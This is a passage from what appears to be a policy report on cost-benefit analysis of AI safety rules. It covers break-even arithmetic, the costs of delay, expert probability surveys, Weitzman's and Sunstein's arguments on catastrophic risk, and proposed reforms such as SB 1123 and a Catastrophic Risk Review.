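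The AI part of the calculation is the weakest. Ord's 10 per cent estimate covers any catastrophe that destroys humanity's long-term potential, including some that people could survive, such as permanent control by AI systems. Shulman and Thornley count all of these catastrophes as mass deaths. They also accept that the risk may be lower this decade than later. Their probabilities, like all estimates of this kind, are judgements rather than measurements.

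### Break-even calculations

Analysts who distrust such probabilities can turn to break-even analysis. Jackson and Frelinger (2025) used it at RAND, an American research organisation, in *Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters*. According to RAND's summary, they examined what must be true for the benefits of prevention, mitigation and response to justify their costs. The events listed in their subtitle range from industrial accidents to "9/11s" and human extinction.

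The same method works for measures that limit the damage from a disaster and for those that make one less likely. The invented Testing Act needs to cut the chance of a grid attack by 30 per cent to break even. An emergency plan with the same cost that left that chance unchanged would need to cut the damage by 30 per cent, from $500 billion to $350 billion.

According to Society Speaks (2026), a public discussion site, RAND researchers also used break-even analysis in 2026 to test whether a major national investment in trustworthy AI research could be justified under a range of assumptions about risks, benefits and costs. If each life is valued at $10 million, a $10 billion research programme would break even by preventing 1,000 expected deaths, which means lowering each American's risk of death by about 3 in a million.

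Suppose a state law costs the state $3 million a year to run, similar to the official estimates for SB 53, and is meant to prevent a disaster that would cost $1 billion. The law breaks even if it cuts the disaster's yearly probability by 0.3 percentage points, for example from 1 per cent to 0.7 per cent.

That figure leaves out what companies spend. If the law covers eight developers and each spends $2 million a year on a safety framework, the total rises to $19 million. If each also pays $3 million for a yearly audit, the total is $43 million. (The company figures are the invented ones used earlier.)

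| Costs included | Total per year | Cut needed for a $1 billion disaster | For a $10 billion disaster | For a $500 billion disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State only | $3 million | 0.3 points | 0.03 points | 0.0006 points |
| State and safety frameworks | $19 million | 1.9 points | 0.19 points | 0.0038 points |
| State, frameworks and audits | $43 million | 4.3 points | 0.43 points | 0.0086 points |

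With all costs included, the law can pay for itself by reducing the risk of a $1 billion disaster only if that disaster would otherwise happen at least once every 23 years or so. If the disaster also killed 100 people, the harm would double to $2 billion, and the law would break even with half the reduction in probability.

The law's cost of about $43 million a year is tiny compared with the harm from a disaster that could kill everyone. Analysts value four or five lives at about that much, so the law would break even if it lowered the yearly chance of a disaster that kills every American by about 1 in 80 million. This is the best argument that standard cost-benefit analysis favours AI safety rules, and it holds even if the real risk is a thousandth of what Shulman and Thornley suppose. But almost any cheap rule would pass the same test if it reduced the risk even slightly, so the calculation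 is little help in choosing between rules.

Analysts could get better figures for the harm if insurers had to price the most severe AI risks. Carpenter (2026) proposes this in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, noting that the federal government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks. It is harder to estimate how much a rule would change the probability of a catastrophe. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 American experts about 11 kinds of legal and policy measure over three rounds in early 2025. The experts doubted that most were feasible or desirable, and their doubts grew with each round. A measure that governments can't put into practice removes no risk, but the experts did not estimate how much risk each measure would remove.

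### The cost of delaying AI's benefits

None of these calculations includes the benefits of AI. A safety rule that delays better models may also delay new medicines and faster economic growth, and a proper cost-benefit analysis would count that loss.

In an earlier paper (2024), Jones supposed that AI would raise economic growth to 10 per cent a year but carry a one-time risk of killing everyone, and considered how much risk people should accept. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) explains that growth alone justifies the risk only if people continue to value extra income highly as they get richer. For most people, becoming ten times richer would not make up for a serious chance of death. But Jones found that relatively large risks can be worth taking if AI also reduces mortality.

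Someone who expects to live another 40 years might expect another 80 if AI transformed medicine. If that person cares only about the expected number of years, gambling on AI would be worth it even with up to a 50 per cent chance of immediate death.

That example compares AI now with no AI at all, whereas most safety rules would only postpone AI. The relevant loss is the people who would die while waiting for the new medicine. About 3 million Americans die each year. The table shows the loss from a one-month delay under different assumptions about AI's benefits, and how much the delay would have to reduce the chance of everyone dying to offset that loss.

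| Benefit that the rule delays by a month | Loss from the delay | Cut needed in the chance of everyone dying |
|---|---|---|
| AI prevents 1 per cent of US deaths | 2,500 lives | 1 in 136,000 |
| AI prevents half of US deaths | 125,000 lives | 1 in 2,700 |
| AI prevents all US deaths | 250,000 lives | 1 in 1,400 |
| AI raises growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year | About $2 trillion over ten years | 1 in 1,600 |

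The last row assumes that a month without the faster growth leaves the economy about 0.7 per cent smaller from then on, which is about $207 billion a year at today's size.

Here too, delay costs far more than paperwork. Even in the first row, the lost lives are worth $25 billion, so preventing a $1 billion disaster would not justify a rule that caused such a delay. To break even, the rule would have to lower the probability of a $500 billion disaster by 5 percentage points. A delay is easier to justify if the danger is human extinction, but if AI could prevent all deaths, a one-year delay would still have to cut the chance of extinction by about 0.9 percentage points. That is nearly all of the 1 per cent risk in Jones's baseline, but less than a fifth of a 5 per cent risk.

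These figures probably overstate the harm to health from delay. The people whom new medicines save would be older on average than the victims of a catastrophe, so the comparison would favour delay more if analysts counted years of life instead of lives. Doctors could also keep using existing models while a rule held back one company's next model. Many rules cause little delay. The Commerce Department's proposal required only reports, whereas the wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei outlined would slow development directly.

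Supporters of faster development also argue that delay may not make people safer. Jones describes research suggesting that humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to face serious dangers but too poor to spend enough on preventing them. Faster growth could end that period sooner. This argument assumes that a richer society would use its wealth to reduce the risk, and that growth would not create worse dangers in the meantime.

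Safety measures can also increase the benefits of AI. Jackson (2026) compares a country that adopts advanced AI first with one that adopts it later but has 5 per cent lower costs from AI accidents. Suppose AI gives each country $100 billion of benefits a year, and accidents cost the first country $96 billion and the second $91.2 billion. If the second country starts five years later, its total gain overtakes the first country's a little over four years after that. It catches up this quickly only because accidents cancel out nearly all the benefits in this example. If accidents cost the first country $20 billion, it would keep its lead for 400 years.

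### Research spending and rules

Jones's percentages are estimates of how much money a society should give up, so they do not show how strict a rule should be. Paying for safety research and imposing a duty on companies have different costs and can fail in different ways.

The budget score would include the full cost of a $10 billion research programme, but not of a rule that cost companies the same amount. Research can also produce methods that nobody uses. Jones describes AI laboratories as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, where each keeps racing because slowing down alone would not stop the others. Such a laboratory may not adopt a safety method that slows it down unless a rule requires every laboratory to adopt it. But a rule can't require a method that researchers haven't found.

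Money may also be hard to spend well. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude) argued that Jones's answer depends on how much risk each dollar removes. People who work on AI safety often accuse each other of making the danger worse, and the commenter feared that spending $100 billion a year could do net harm. In Jones's model, extra spending never increases the risk.

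Some policies combine the two approaches. Jones asks whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips that companies use to train AI, and spend the revenue on safety research. Such a tax would also slow development somewhat.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modelled a similar choice for a single laboratory. The laboratory initially devotes 50 per cent of its computing power to research on stronger models, 45 per cent to customers and 5 per cent to safety research. A regulator wants more safety research and can take the computing power from either of the other two uses. If it comes from customers, they lose some services now, but every new model still arrives on time. Taking it from research on stronger models gives safety researchers more time, but delays the benefits of those models and lengthens the period in which a dangerous model could cause harm.

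Gan assumed that without any change, AI would go from automating programmers' work to outperforming top experts in 18 months. In one version, the chance of losing control of AI during that period was 25 per cent. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early in the period, cut the chance to 14 per cent, and customers lost the equivalent of about two months of service. The best rule that also slowed work on stronger models improved on this by less than one percentage point. The probabilities come from a scenario, so the result is mainly useful for comparing policies.

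The larger the share of its computing power a laboratory devotes to stronger models, the less delay each cut to that work causes. In Gan's model, slowing that work becomes the cheaper way to fund safety once it takes up more than 64 per cent of the laboratory's computing power. According to one leading laboratory's 2026 accounts, at least 73 per cent of its computing spending went to uses other than serving paying customers.

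## Why might rare catastrophes still be undercounted?

Standard arithmetic strongly favours cheap rules against an AI disaster, but official analysts have hardly ever done it. Critics blame several features of the official methods, such as the omission of benefits from budget scores, the discount rate, and the requirement that agencies justify acting but not waiting. Some of these clearly push estimates down, while others matter only to people with particular views about risk or future generations.

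### Benefits without a price

Budget scores, fiscal notes and mandate estimates leave out the harm a bill prevents, because legislators designed them to measure costs. This may hurt rules against catastrophes more than other safety rules, though that is less certain. Estimates for a bill on school-bus seat belts also leave out the injuries it would prevent, but its supporters can bring injured children's parents to a hearing, and legislators can weigh their testimony against the cost. A disaster that has never happened has no victims to testify. Still, the effect on AI bills has probably been modest, because CBO estimated that the ones it scored would cost the Treasury little, and state costs explain few of the cuts to California's bills.

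Regulatory impact analyses include benefits, but most contain too few numbers to compare those benefits with the costs. The gap is likely to be wider for catastrophes because, as Livermore notes, current techniques can't easily value some of their effects. Elaborate models can also leave out the worst cases. Phillips-Robins reported in 2022 that the US government based its social cost of carbon, the estimated damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide, partly on models that omitted extreme warming, which a reader could not tell from the final dollar figure alone.

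There is clear evidence that analysts leave many benefits without a dollar value, but less evidence that officials then treat those benefits as zero. The Commerce Department proposed its reporting rule for AI developers without estimating its benefits in dollars, and a federal appeals court has accepted that some benefits cannot be measured.

### Short horizons and discounting

A budget score covers ten years, so it would miss a disaster in the eleventh year even if the Treasury paid the full cost. Livermore gives the example of an asteroid strike with a one-in-a-million chance each year. The chance is only 1 in 100,000 over a decade, so every official who looks a decade ahead can reasonably ignore it, but it rises to about 5 per cent over 50,000 years.

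How much discounting affects a regulatory impact analysis depends on when the danger comes. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of the world's people within five years. If AI advances rapidly, the median expert put the chance at 1 per cent by 2030, 5 per cent by 2050 and 10 per cent by 2100.

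If an analyst discounts the risk in each of those periods from its midpoint, the 10 percentage points count as about 4.8 at a 3 per cent rate and 2.6 at 7 per cent. Discounting could therefore remove between half and three-quarters of the estimated benefit of a rule that reduced the risk evenly. That is a large cut, but experts' probability estimates differ by much more.

### The value of a life

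The value of a statistical life reflects small risks that people face separately, so it may be poorly suited to disasters. If a pollutant gave each of 340 million Americans a separate 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, it would be expected to kill 3,400 people, a loss of $34 billion at $10 million a life. A 1-in-100,000 chance that all Americans die together has the same expected death toll, so an analyst would give it the same value. Many people would think the second risk far worse, because nobody would be left to rebuild the country.

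Livermore objects that adding up the value of each person alive misses the loss of everyone who would have lived later. This is correct, but it is a bias only if those people should count, which is a moral question that economists can't settle. The standard figure is also large. The lives of 340 million Americans come to $3,400 trillion, more than five times the $600 trillion that the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner offered as a minimum cost of human extinction.

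The usual value of $10 million a life may even be too high for large risks. It implies that a person would pay $5 million to remove a 50 per cent chance of death, which few people could afford.

### Disagreement about the probability

An agency including AI catastrophe in an impact analysis would have no accepted probability to use. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares AI researchers surveyed in 2023, whose median estimate was 5 per cent, with the audience at a Harvard event, whose mean estimate was 50.5 per cent, though the audience had chosen to attend a talk on the subject. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, 22 people who disagreed about the danger worked together, and the two sides' forecasts differed by a factor of more than 150.

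| Who | What they estimated | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Human extinction or permanent, severe loss of power | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is slow | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | Median 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | The same | Median 10% |
| Users of the forecasting site Metaculus, March 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction by 2100, AI's share | About 3% |
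| Concerned group in the collaboration | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptical group in the collaboration | The same | 0.12% |

Prominent individuals disagree even more. *The Economics of p(doom)*, which also gives the Metaculus figure, lists Yann LeCun's estimate as zero. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's as 99.9 per cent. The two papers report different estimates for Geoffrey Hinton, about 50 per cent in one and 10 to 20 per cent in the other. Many experts give no time limit, and some count only extinction while others include a permanent loss of human control.

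Experts disagree about existential risk partly because some know more about the subject than others. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that many skilled AI researchers had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety. But this doesn't show that the better-informed group is right, since people who already fear a danger are more likely to study it.

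The effect on a cost-benefit analysis can be enormous. In a comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, a reader gave the range of forecasts from an earlier tournament on existential risk. After leaving out a few participants, the 5th percentile for AI extinction by 2100 was about one in a million and the 95th was 37 per cent. Suppose a rule removes one-hundredth of the risk, whatever the risk is. Counting only American lives, and without discounting, its benefit would be:

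- about $32 million at the 5th percentile
- about $41 billion at the sceptical group's 0.12 per cent
- about $12.6 trillion at the 95th percentile.

A law that cost $43 million a year, like the one with audits in the earlier break-even example, would cost about $3.2 billion over 75 years. It would easily pass a cost-benefit test on the sceptical group's figure and fail only near the bottom of the range. Disagreement about probability matters much more for expensive rules, provided the cheap rule removes a hundredth of the risk.

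Experts agree more about smaller disasters. The median expert in the 2026 survey gave a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70 per cent. An agency could use those figures with much less fear of ridicule.

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that nobody can list the harms advanced AI might cause, let alone estimate how often they will happen. A drug regulator may not know how often a new medicine will damage the liver, but doctors know what liver damage looks like and what it costs. Any impact analysis built from scenarios counts only the AI disasters that analysts have imagined, so its total is probably too low. This is not always so, because some fears are exaggerated, and Carpenter and colleagues expect that working through scenarios in detail would calm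 some of them.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman argued that ignorance about the worst outcomes should make governments more cautious. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) is about distributions with a "fat tail", in which the probability of an outcome falls slowly as the outcome becomes more extreme.

Men's heights have a thin tail. Most American men are within a few inches of the average, and no one has ever been nine feet tall. Changes in share prices have a fat tail. Phillips-Robins notes that the largest monthly rise in the main US share index since 1871 was 50.3 per cent, whereas the expected maximum under a thin-tailed distribution with the same average and spread would be about 16 per cent.

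*Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck, 2010) compares two made-up forecasts of global warming that give almost the same chance of 4.5°C or more. Pindyck assumed that warming makes people poorer, with a 91 per cent loss of income at 10°C, and that an extra dollar is worth more to people the poorer they are. The last two columns below show the chance of each outcome multiplied by the value of an extra dollar at the lowest warming that outcome includes.

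| Warming of at least | Chance, thin tail | Chance, fat tail | Value of an extra dollar (today = 1) | Chance × value, thin | Chance × value, fat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5°C | 10.5% | 10.3% | 30 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| 10°C | 0.67% | 4.1% | 121 | 0.8 | 5.0 |
| 20°C | 0.0045% | 1.7% | 441 | 0.02 | 7.5 |

The worst outcomes soon stop mattering if the tail is thin, but if it is fat, each worse outcome adds more than the last to the expected value of an extra dollar in that future, which grows without limit. Society should then be willing to give up almost everything it has to reduce the risk slightly, a result called the dismal theorem.

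Weitzman also explained why tails might be fat. Even if outcomes follow a thin-tailed curve, analysts must estimate its spread from limited observations and allow for the chance that it is much wider than they think. When they combine all the possible curves, the result has a fat tail, however much data they collect. Extreme outcomes matter more when the evidence about them is vaguer.

Weitzman did not believe that society should spend everything to avoid a catastrophe. To get a finite answer, he put a limit on the loss, like the value of a statistical life but for all of civilisation, and found that the answer depends heavily on that limit. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was more committed to the simple ideas behind the argument than to the theorem's details.

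### Replies to Weitzman

In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) objected that the theorem leads to implausible conclusions. If the loss from total ruin is infinite, a government should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a strike were one in a hundred billion billion. People don't treat risks to their own lives that way, and governments don't act that way either.

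Nordhaus also showed that a fat tail produces the theorem's infinite result only if the tail is very fat or people are extremely averse to risk. He examined falls in output per person, many caused by wars, in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Falls of more than half were surprisingly common, at about 1 per cent of country-years, but the tail was still too thin for the theorem to apply unless people were more averse to risk than economists normally find.

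Nordhaus's other objection is that the theorem leaves out policy. If no country could stop the largest asteroids, their fat tail would be no reason to spend more on deflecting asteroids. Similarly, a terrible AI outcome adds to a rule's benefits only if the rule makes that outcome less likely. Nordhaus accepted that the theorem might still fit some other risk, and his candidates included "robotic enslavement".

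Pindyck answered Weitzman by capping the value of an extra dollar, since even death is not an infinite loss. With a cap, the fat tail does not always justify more spending than the thin one. If the value stops rising at 5°C of warming, an extra dollar is worth on average 10.4 times today's value with the thin tail and 7.9 times with the fat one. If it stops at 20°C, the figures are 13.0 and 20.8. Phillips-Robins objects that the choice of cap is arbitrary, though he thinks any cap is better than none.

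Pindyck added that people face many possible catastrophes. If there were twelve, and society would pay 10 per cent of GDP to avoid each one separately, the total would be 120 per cent of GDP. Estimates of what society should spend on AI risk alone, such as the 8.1 per cent average in Jones's model, don't account for the other catastrophes society would also pay to avoid.

Weitzman's dismal theorem is weak evidence that analysts undercount human extinction, because the usual value of a life already gives extinction a finite cost. The theorem is more useful as a criticism of analysts who consider only moderately bad outcomes. In the analysis of filtered vents, for example, the result depended on how severe an accident the staff chose to model.

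### Sunstein's conditions for avoiding the worst case

If nobody knows the probabilities of rare catastrophes, officials could stop using them. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, distinguishes risk, where people can give odds for each outcome, from uncertainty, where they can name the outcomes but not the odds. He thinks AI may be an example of uncertainty.

Break-even analysis can still help if the uncertainty has limits. A rule that costs $100 million and has benefits between $150 million and $5 billion is worth having, whatever the odds within that range. But the analysis can't help if the benefits could be anything from nothing to the survival of humanity.

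An alternative is the maximin rule, which tells people to choose the option with the least bad worst outcome. Sunstein takes an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. One choice will bring you either $100 or a bullet, and the other either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, you should take the second. Sunstein borrows three conditions for using the rule from another philosopher, John Rawls:

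- Nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes, or any estimate is extremely uncertain.
- The person choosing cares little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees.
- The other options could end in something the person could hardly accept.

Advanced AI arguably meets the first and last of these conditions. It does not obviously meet the condition about gains, because a society that gives up AI may also give up new medicines and much higher incomes. The maximin rule can support a duty to report dangerous incidents, because such a duty gives up very little, but a long halt to development is much harder to defend with this rule.

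Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the maximin rule "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general, because it would usually make people worse off. It can impose heavy costs, create new dangers that are just as uncertain, and prevent unlikely but enormous benefits, which he calls "miracles". Phillips-Robins illustrates the problem with a heart drug that would save thousands of lives but has a 0.001 per cent chance of an undiscovered flaw that harms millions. A regulator following the rule would have to reject the drug.

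Phillips-Robins also doubts that officials can avoid using probabilities. A regulator who allows or bans a new technology is in effect judging how great the danger is. Gardiner would apply the rule only to realistic threats, but an official needs at least a rough probability to decide which threats are realistic. The rule also doesn't help when every option leaves some chance of disaster, as every AI policy does. It therefore supports cheap precautions but is a poor replacement for cost-benefit analysis.

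### Why agencies do nothing

Livermore thinks these problems of method matter less than the decision about which risks to analyse, because nobody reviews an agency's choice to do nothing. Courts can order an agency to act when it has delayed unreasonably, but they demand so much from the people who sue that Livermore calls this power "nearly a dead letter".

This would not matter if agencies always regulated as much as the law allowed, since reviewers would only need to restrain them. The economist William Niskanen argued that agency heads try to expand their budgets and powers. Livermore replies that a larger budget doesn't raise agency heads' pay and brings more scrutiny from Congress, and that some political appointees want to shrink their agencies.

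Catastrophes may get too little attention for legal, political and psychological reasons. Responsibility is often unclear. Before Covid-19, for example, many levels of government shared pandemic preparation, and none was clearly in charge. Voters in one country receive only part of the benefit of preventing a global disaster, and future victims can't vote. People also ignore very small probabilities and avoid thinking about dreadful events.

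The legal part of this argument is well supported, but Livermore does not show how many worthwhile rules agencies have failed to write, and he accepts that presidents often push agencies to act after a visible crisis. The situation has also changed since 2022, when no agency had taken the lead on AI. In June 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Officials can act quickly on AI when they believe a danger is immediate, but this does not mean they look for distant dangers.

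### The case against giving catastrophes more weight

Very large losses can justify almost any rule, as the break-even figures for extinction showed. The cut in risk needed to justify such a rule would be too small for anyone to measure, so an official could pass the test by asserting it. An opponent could claim that the same rule raises the risk by the same amount, perhaps because it helps less careful developers catch up.

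Posner discusses some scientists' suggestion that particle accelerators had a tiny chance of creating a form of matter that would destroy the Earth. If a large enough loss justifies action no matter how unlikely it is, governments should have banned accelerators. Phillips-Robins answers that a claim to save billions of lives often means the analyst has made a mistake, so officials should rely more on what they know about similar policies and demand a convincing argument in words. Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) quotes a stricter test, which counts unlikely catastrophes only if credible scientific evidence supports them. An AI-assisted cyberattack could meet that test more easily than human extinction.

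People may also exaggerate the danger. Livermore concedes that people tend to overestimate vivid or frightening risks, and that films have made some catastrophes easy to imagine. The 2026 survey is some evidence against this for AI. The public gave a 35 per cent chance of an AI disaster with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050, far below the experts' 62 per cent. But such a disaster would be much smaller than extinction, the subject of most of the films.

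Sceptics add that AI catastrophe has no track record. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of its probability are meaningless without past data. The investor Martin Casado wants governments to wait until they know how much risk AI adds beyond that of existing computer systems. Casper and colleagues, who quote both, reply that demanding evidence of past harm leads governments to neglect new kinds of harm. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and that record encouraged engineers to discount the warnings. Casper and colleagues also point out that tobacco and oil companies used to ask for more evidence. That is a reason to suspect companies' motives, but it doesn't prove that the evidence about AI is good.

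The most serious objection is that supporters have rarely shown that a particular rule would reduce the risk. Nobody has evidence for published safety frameworks or yearly audits as strong as the evidence EPA had on lead in petrol. If these measures do not prevent disasters, their benefit is zero whether the risk is 0.12 or 20 per cent.

### Method and politics

The critics are right that some benefits go unpriced, that some models omit extreme outcomes, and that a 7 per cent discount rate greatly reduces the weight given to harm decades away. Economists could address these problems of method without changing any law. Whether to count future people is a moral choice, though it appears in analyses as a technical assumption.

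Political decisions also cause undercounting. Legislators decided that budget scores should leave out the harm a bill prevents, and presidents and agency heads choose which risks their staff study. For AI, these decisions probably matter more than the faults in the method. Using the usual value of a life and the sceptical group's probability, an agency could already make a case for a cheap rule that removed a hundredth of the risk, though it would need evidence that the rule could do so.

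## How could cost estimates be made to count avoided disasters?

Reformers have proposed several ways to count avoided disasters in official estimates. Some proposals would change what legislators see when they vote on a bill, and others would make federal agencies look for large risks that nobody has told them to regulate. Congress and the California legislature have each considered such a bill, but neither has passed one. H.R. 580, the House bill on mandates, would instead give costs more weight.

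### Savings after the tenth year

A vaccination programme may cost the government money this year and save Medicare money 25 years from now, too late for a ten-year budget score. The Preventive Health Savings Act would let CBO show the later savings. Under the U.S. Senate's *Preventive Health Savings Act* (2025), which Senator Angus King introduced with three co-sponsors, the process would work like this:

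1. The chair and senior minority member of the chamber's budget committee, and their counterparts on the committee responsible for the bill, ask CBO for a longer estimate. All four must agree.
2. CBO's director decides whether the bill would use preventive health care to reduce net federal spending in years 11 to 30.
3. If it would, CBO adds an estimate of the reduction to its figures and explains the basis for it.
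4. Members can cite the estimate in debate, but they can't use it to satisfy a budget rule.

The House Budget Committee (2024) approved an earlier version by 30 votes to 0, and the House passed it in March 2024. CBO's *H.R. 766, Dr. Michael C. Burgess Preventive Health Savings Act* (2024) estimated that the extra work would cost less than $500,000. The bill lapsed at the end of that Congress. House members reintroduced it in July 2025, but CongressDocket's *H.R. 4464 Preventive Health Savings Act* lists no action after its referral to the budget committee on the day it was introduced.

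CBO already does some of this for health policy. CBO (2009) told a congressman that its scores include the savings it expects from preventive care as well as the cost. In January 2026, it told Congress that it had also given figures beyond ten years for proposals on anti-obesity drugs and cigarette taxes, and that it was building the capacity to analyse lasting cures (CBO 2026).

Estimates that cover more years may disappoint the people who ask for them. CBO studied the long-term effects of enrolling more children in Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, and estimated that these effects would offset between a quarter and a half of the cost if the government borrowed the money. It also warned that uncertainty can compound over time. According to the American Action Forum's *Weekly Checkup*, people who live longer also tend to cost Medicare and Social Security more. The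 problem would be worse for a disaster that kills many people, because an estimate that counted only the Treasury's money would include the pensions that the dead would have received as a saving.

The act would not apply to most AI bills, since it covers only measures that protect health and are supported by scientific evidence, such as clinical trials or epidemiological models. A bill against AI-designed pathogens might qualify. Congress would have to write a broader version to cover the others.

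The invented Testing Act can show what a broader version might do. Suppose a grid attack would do $500 billion of damage, of which the Treasury would pay $100 billion, and testing cut the yearly chance of an attack from 1 in 1,000 to 0.7 in 1,000. The expected saving would be $30 million a year, or $600 million over years 11 to 30, while the testing office would cost $200 million to run. If the true yearly chance without testing were 1 in 10,000 and testing cut it by the same proportion, the saving over those years would be only $60 million, and the act would be a net cost to the budget.

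CBO would have to choose between those probabilities, and whichever side lost would accuse it of bias. It would also have to use an expected value instead of its usual middle outcome, as it does for terrorism insurance, but it would have no industry models to rely on.

Supporters of disaster mitigation, such as flood defences and stronger buildings, want a similar credit. Congress has already promised the terrorism payments, but it often approves disaster aid only after the disaster, so a bill that prevents the damage has no promised spending to reduce. Congress could tell CBO to assume that it will keep paying for disasters as it has in the past. Floods and hurricanes happen often enough to calculate an average, but AI disasters do not.

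Congress could instead promise now to pay part of the losses from an AI disaster. A safety law would then show savings in its budget score, but the promise would cost money and might make AI companies less careful.

A sponsor could also abuse these credits by using doubtful savings in 2050 to pay for definite spending in 2027. The Preventive Health Savings Act prevents this by keeping the long-term figure out of budget enforcement. As a result, the figure could persuade members to support a bill but could not help it past a procedural obstacle.

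### California's SB 1123

California agencies must write a full economic analysis of any "major regulation", meaning one with an economic impact of more than $50 million on the state's businesses and residents. The study that forecast 98,000 lost jobs from the privacy agency's rules was one of these analyses.

California's Department of Finance tells agencies to add a rule's benefits to its costs when they compare the total with the $50 million threshold for a full analysis. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senate Passes Senator Wiener’s Bill To Strengthen California’s Ability to Protect Consumers* gives the example of a rule with $26 million of benefits and $25 million of costs, which has an "impact" of $51 million and needs the full analysis. Wiener's SB 1123 would have made agencies count any benefits or savings that might result "directly or indirectly" from a rule as an offset to its costs, according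 to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1123* (2026).

The table compares the two methods. Its hypothetical AI rule would make eight developers spend $5 million each on safety frameworks and audits.

| Rule | Cost | Benefit | Benefits added (present method) | Benefits subtracted (SB 1123) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener's example | $25 million | $26 million | $51 million, full analysis | Net benefit, no full analysis |
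| AI rule, benefits described in words | $40 million | No figure | $40 million, no full analysis | $40 million, no full analysis |
| AI rule, avoided disasters valued | $40 million | $60 million | $100 million, full analysis | Net benefit, no full analysis |
| Plastic packaging rule, over ten years | $21 billion | $53.3 billion | $74.3 billion, full analysis | Net benefit, no full analysis |

The present method therefore discourages an agency from putting a value on the disasters its rule would prevent. If the agency in the example did so, it would have to complete a full analysis, which Wiener says takes an average of 590 days and costs $1.2 million. SB 1123 would have removed that disincentive, but it would also have let the agency skip the document in which it had to defend the $60 million.

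Opponents objected mainly to the second effect. In its letter *SB 1123 (Wiener)*, CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, argued that any agency could escape scrutiny by estimating that its rule would do more good than harm, and asked what agency would propose a rule that did not. It said that none of the plastic packaging rule, the privacy rules and a set of changes to the state's carbon market with $81 billion of costs would have needed a full analysis under the bill. The people who pay for a rule are often not the people who gain from it, so a net figure can also hide a large cost to one industry. The Department of Finance currently checks an agency's assumptions and can send an analysis back, but a bad analysis does not stop the rule.

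The two sides also disagreed about how often the requirement applies. Wiener counted more than 300 regulations subject to the process between 2014 and 2026, while CalChamber counted three completed analyses in 2025. CalChamber conceded that counting completed analyses is not the same as counting the rules that triggered one.

The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 1123 (Wiener)* (2026) reported that the state's water board expected the bill to cost it about $900,000 a year for extra staff and economic modelling. Most of the other agencies that replied expected to absorb the extra work or to have none. The committee added that agencies might save money if fewer of their rules counted as major.

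The committee approved SB 1123 by 5 votes to 2 on 14 May 2026 (California Senate, *Administrative Procedure Act*, 2026). The same day, it stopped two Republican bills that would have given legislators the final say on major regulations (Nieves, *California lawmakers kill air regulator oversight bills*, 2026). The full Senate passed SB 1123 by 26 votes to 8. In June, the bill came off an Assembly committee's agenda after legislators raised concerns, according to the Orange County Business Council (2026), which had opposed it. It then missed the July deadline for policy committees (CalChamber, *Alert*, 2026).

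SB 1123 would not have affected duties that the legislature writes directly into a statute, such as those in SB 53. It would have mattered if a later AI law told a state agency to write the detailed rules.

### The Catastrophic Risk Review

Changing how an agency adds up benefits does not help if no agency starts work on the risk. Livermore therefore proposes that OIRA should also search for worthwhile rules that nobody has written. The Catastrophic Risk Review would have these steps:

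1. The president orders a government-wide review, so that agencies take it seriously.
2. OIRA runs the review with a group of officials from other agencies, who supply expertise and help to win their agencies' support.
3. The public gets at least one chance to suggest risks and ways of dealing with them.
4. OIRA and the agencies compare possible responses by their costs and benefits and look for those with the largest net gain. They consider research funding and new legislation as well as regulation.
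5. OIRA sends each finding to whoever can act on it. An agency might receive a proposed rule, and Congress a request for money or legal powers. OIRA might also revise its own guidance on cost-benefit analysis.
6. Once OIRA has dealt with the backlog of neglected risks, it updates the review at intervals.

Under President George W. Bush, OIRA's head, John Graham, sent agencies about a dozen public "prompt letters" asking them to act. One asked the Food and Drug Administration to proceed with labels for trans fat in food, which Livermore considers perhaps the most successful. Another asked the workplace safety agency to consider requiring defibrillators. Graham also sent a letter asking agencies to reconsider several dozen rules that OIRA thought too costly.

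President Obama later ordered agencies to review their existing rules and decide which to change, expand or repeal. Agencies had to submit draft plans to OIRA, collect public comments and then publish final plans. They identified several hundred changes expected to save billions of dollars on net.

These precedents show that OIRA can set agencies' priorities, but they support only part of Livermore's proposal. The Obama review covered existing rules, and its best-known results were savings. The prompt letters led to new rules, but on subjects such as food labels and car crashes, where officials had data on past harm. Livermore accepts that neither effort had overwhelming results and that both may have distracted agencies from better projects.

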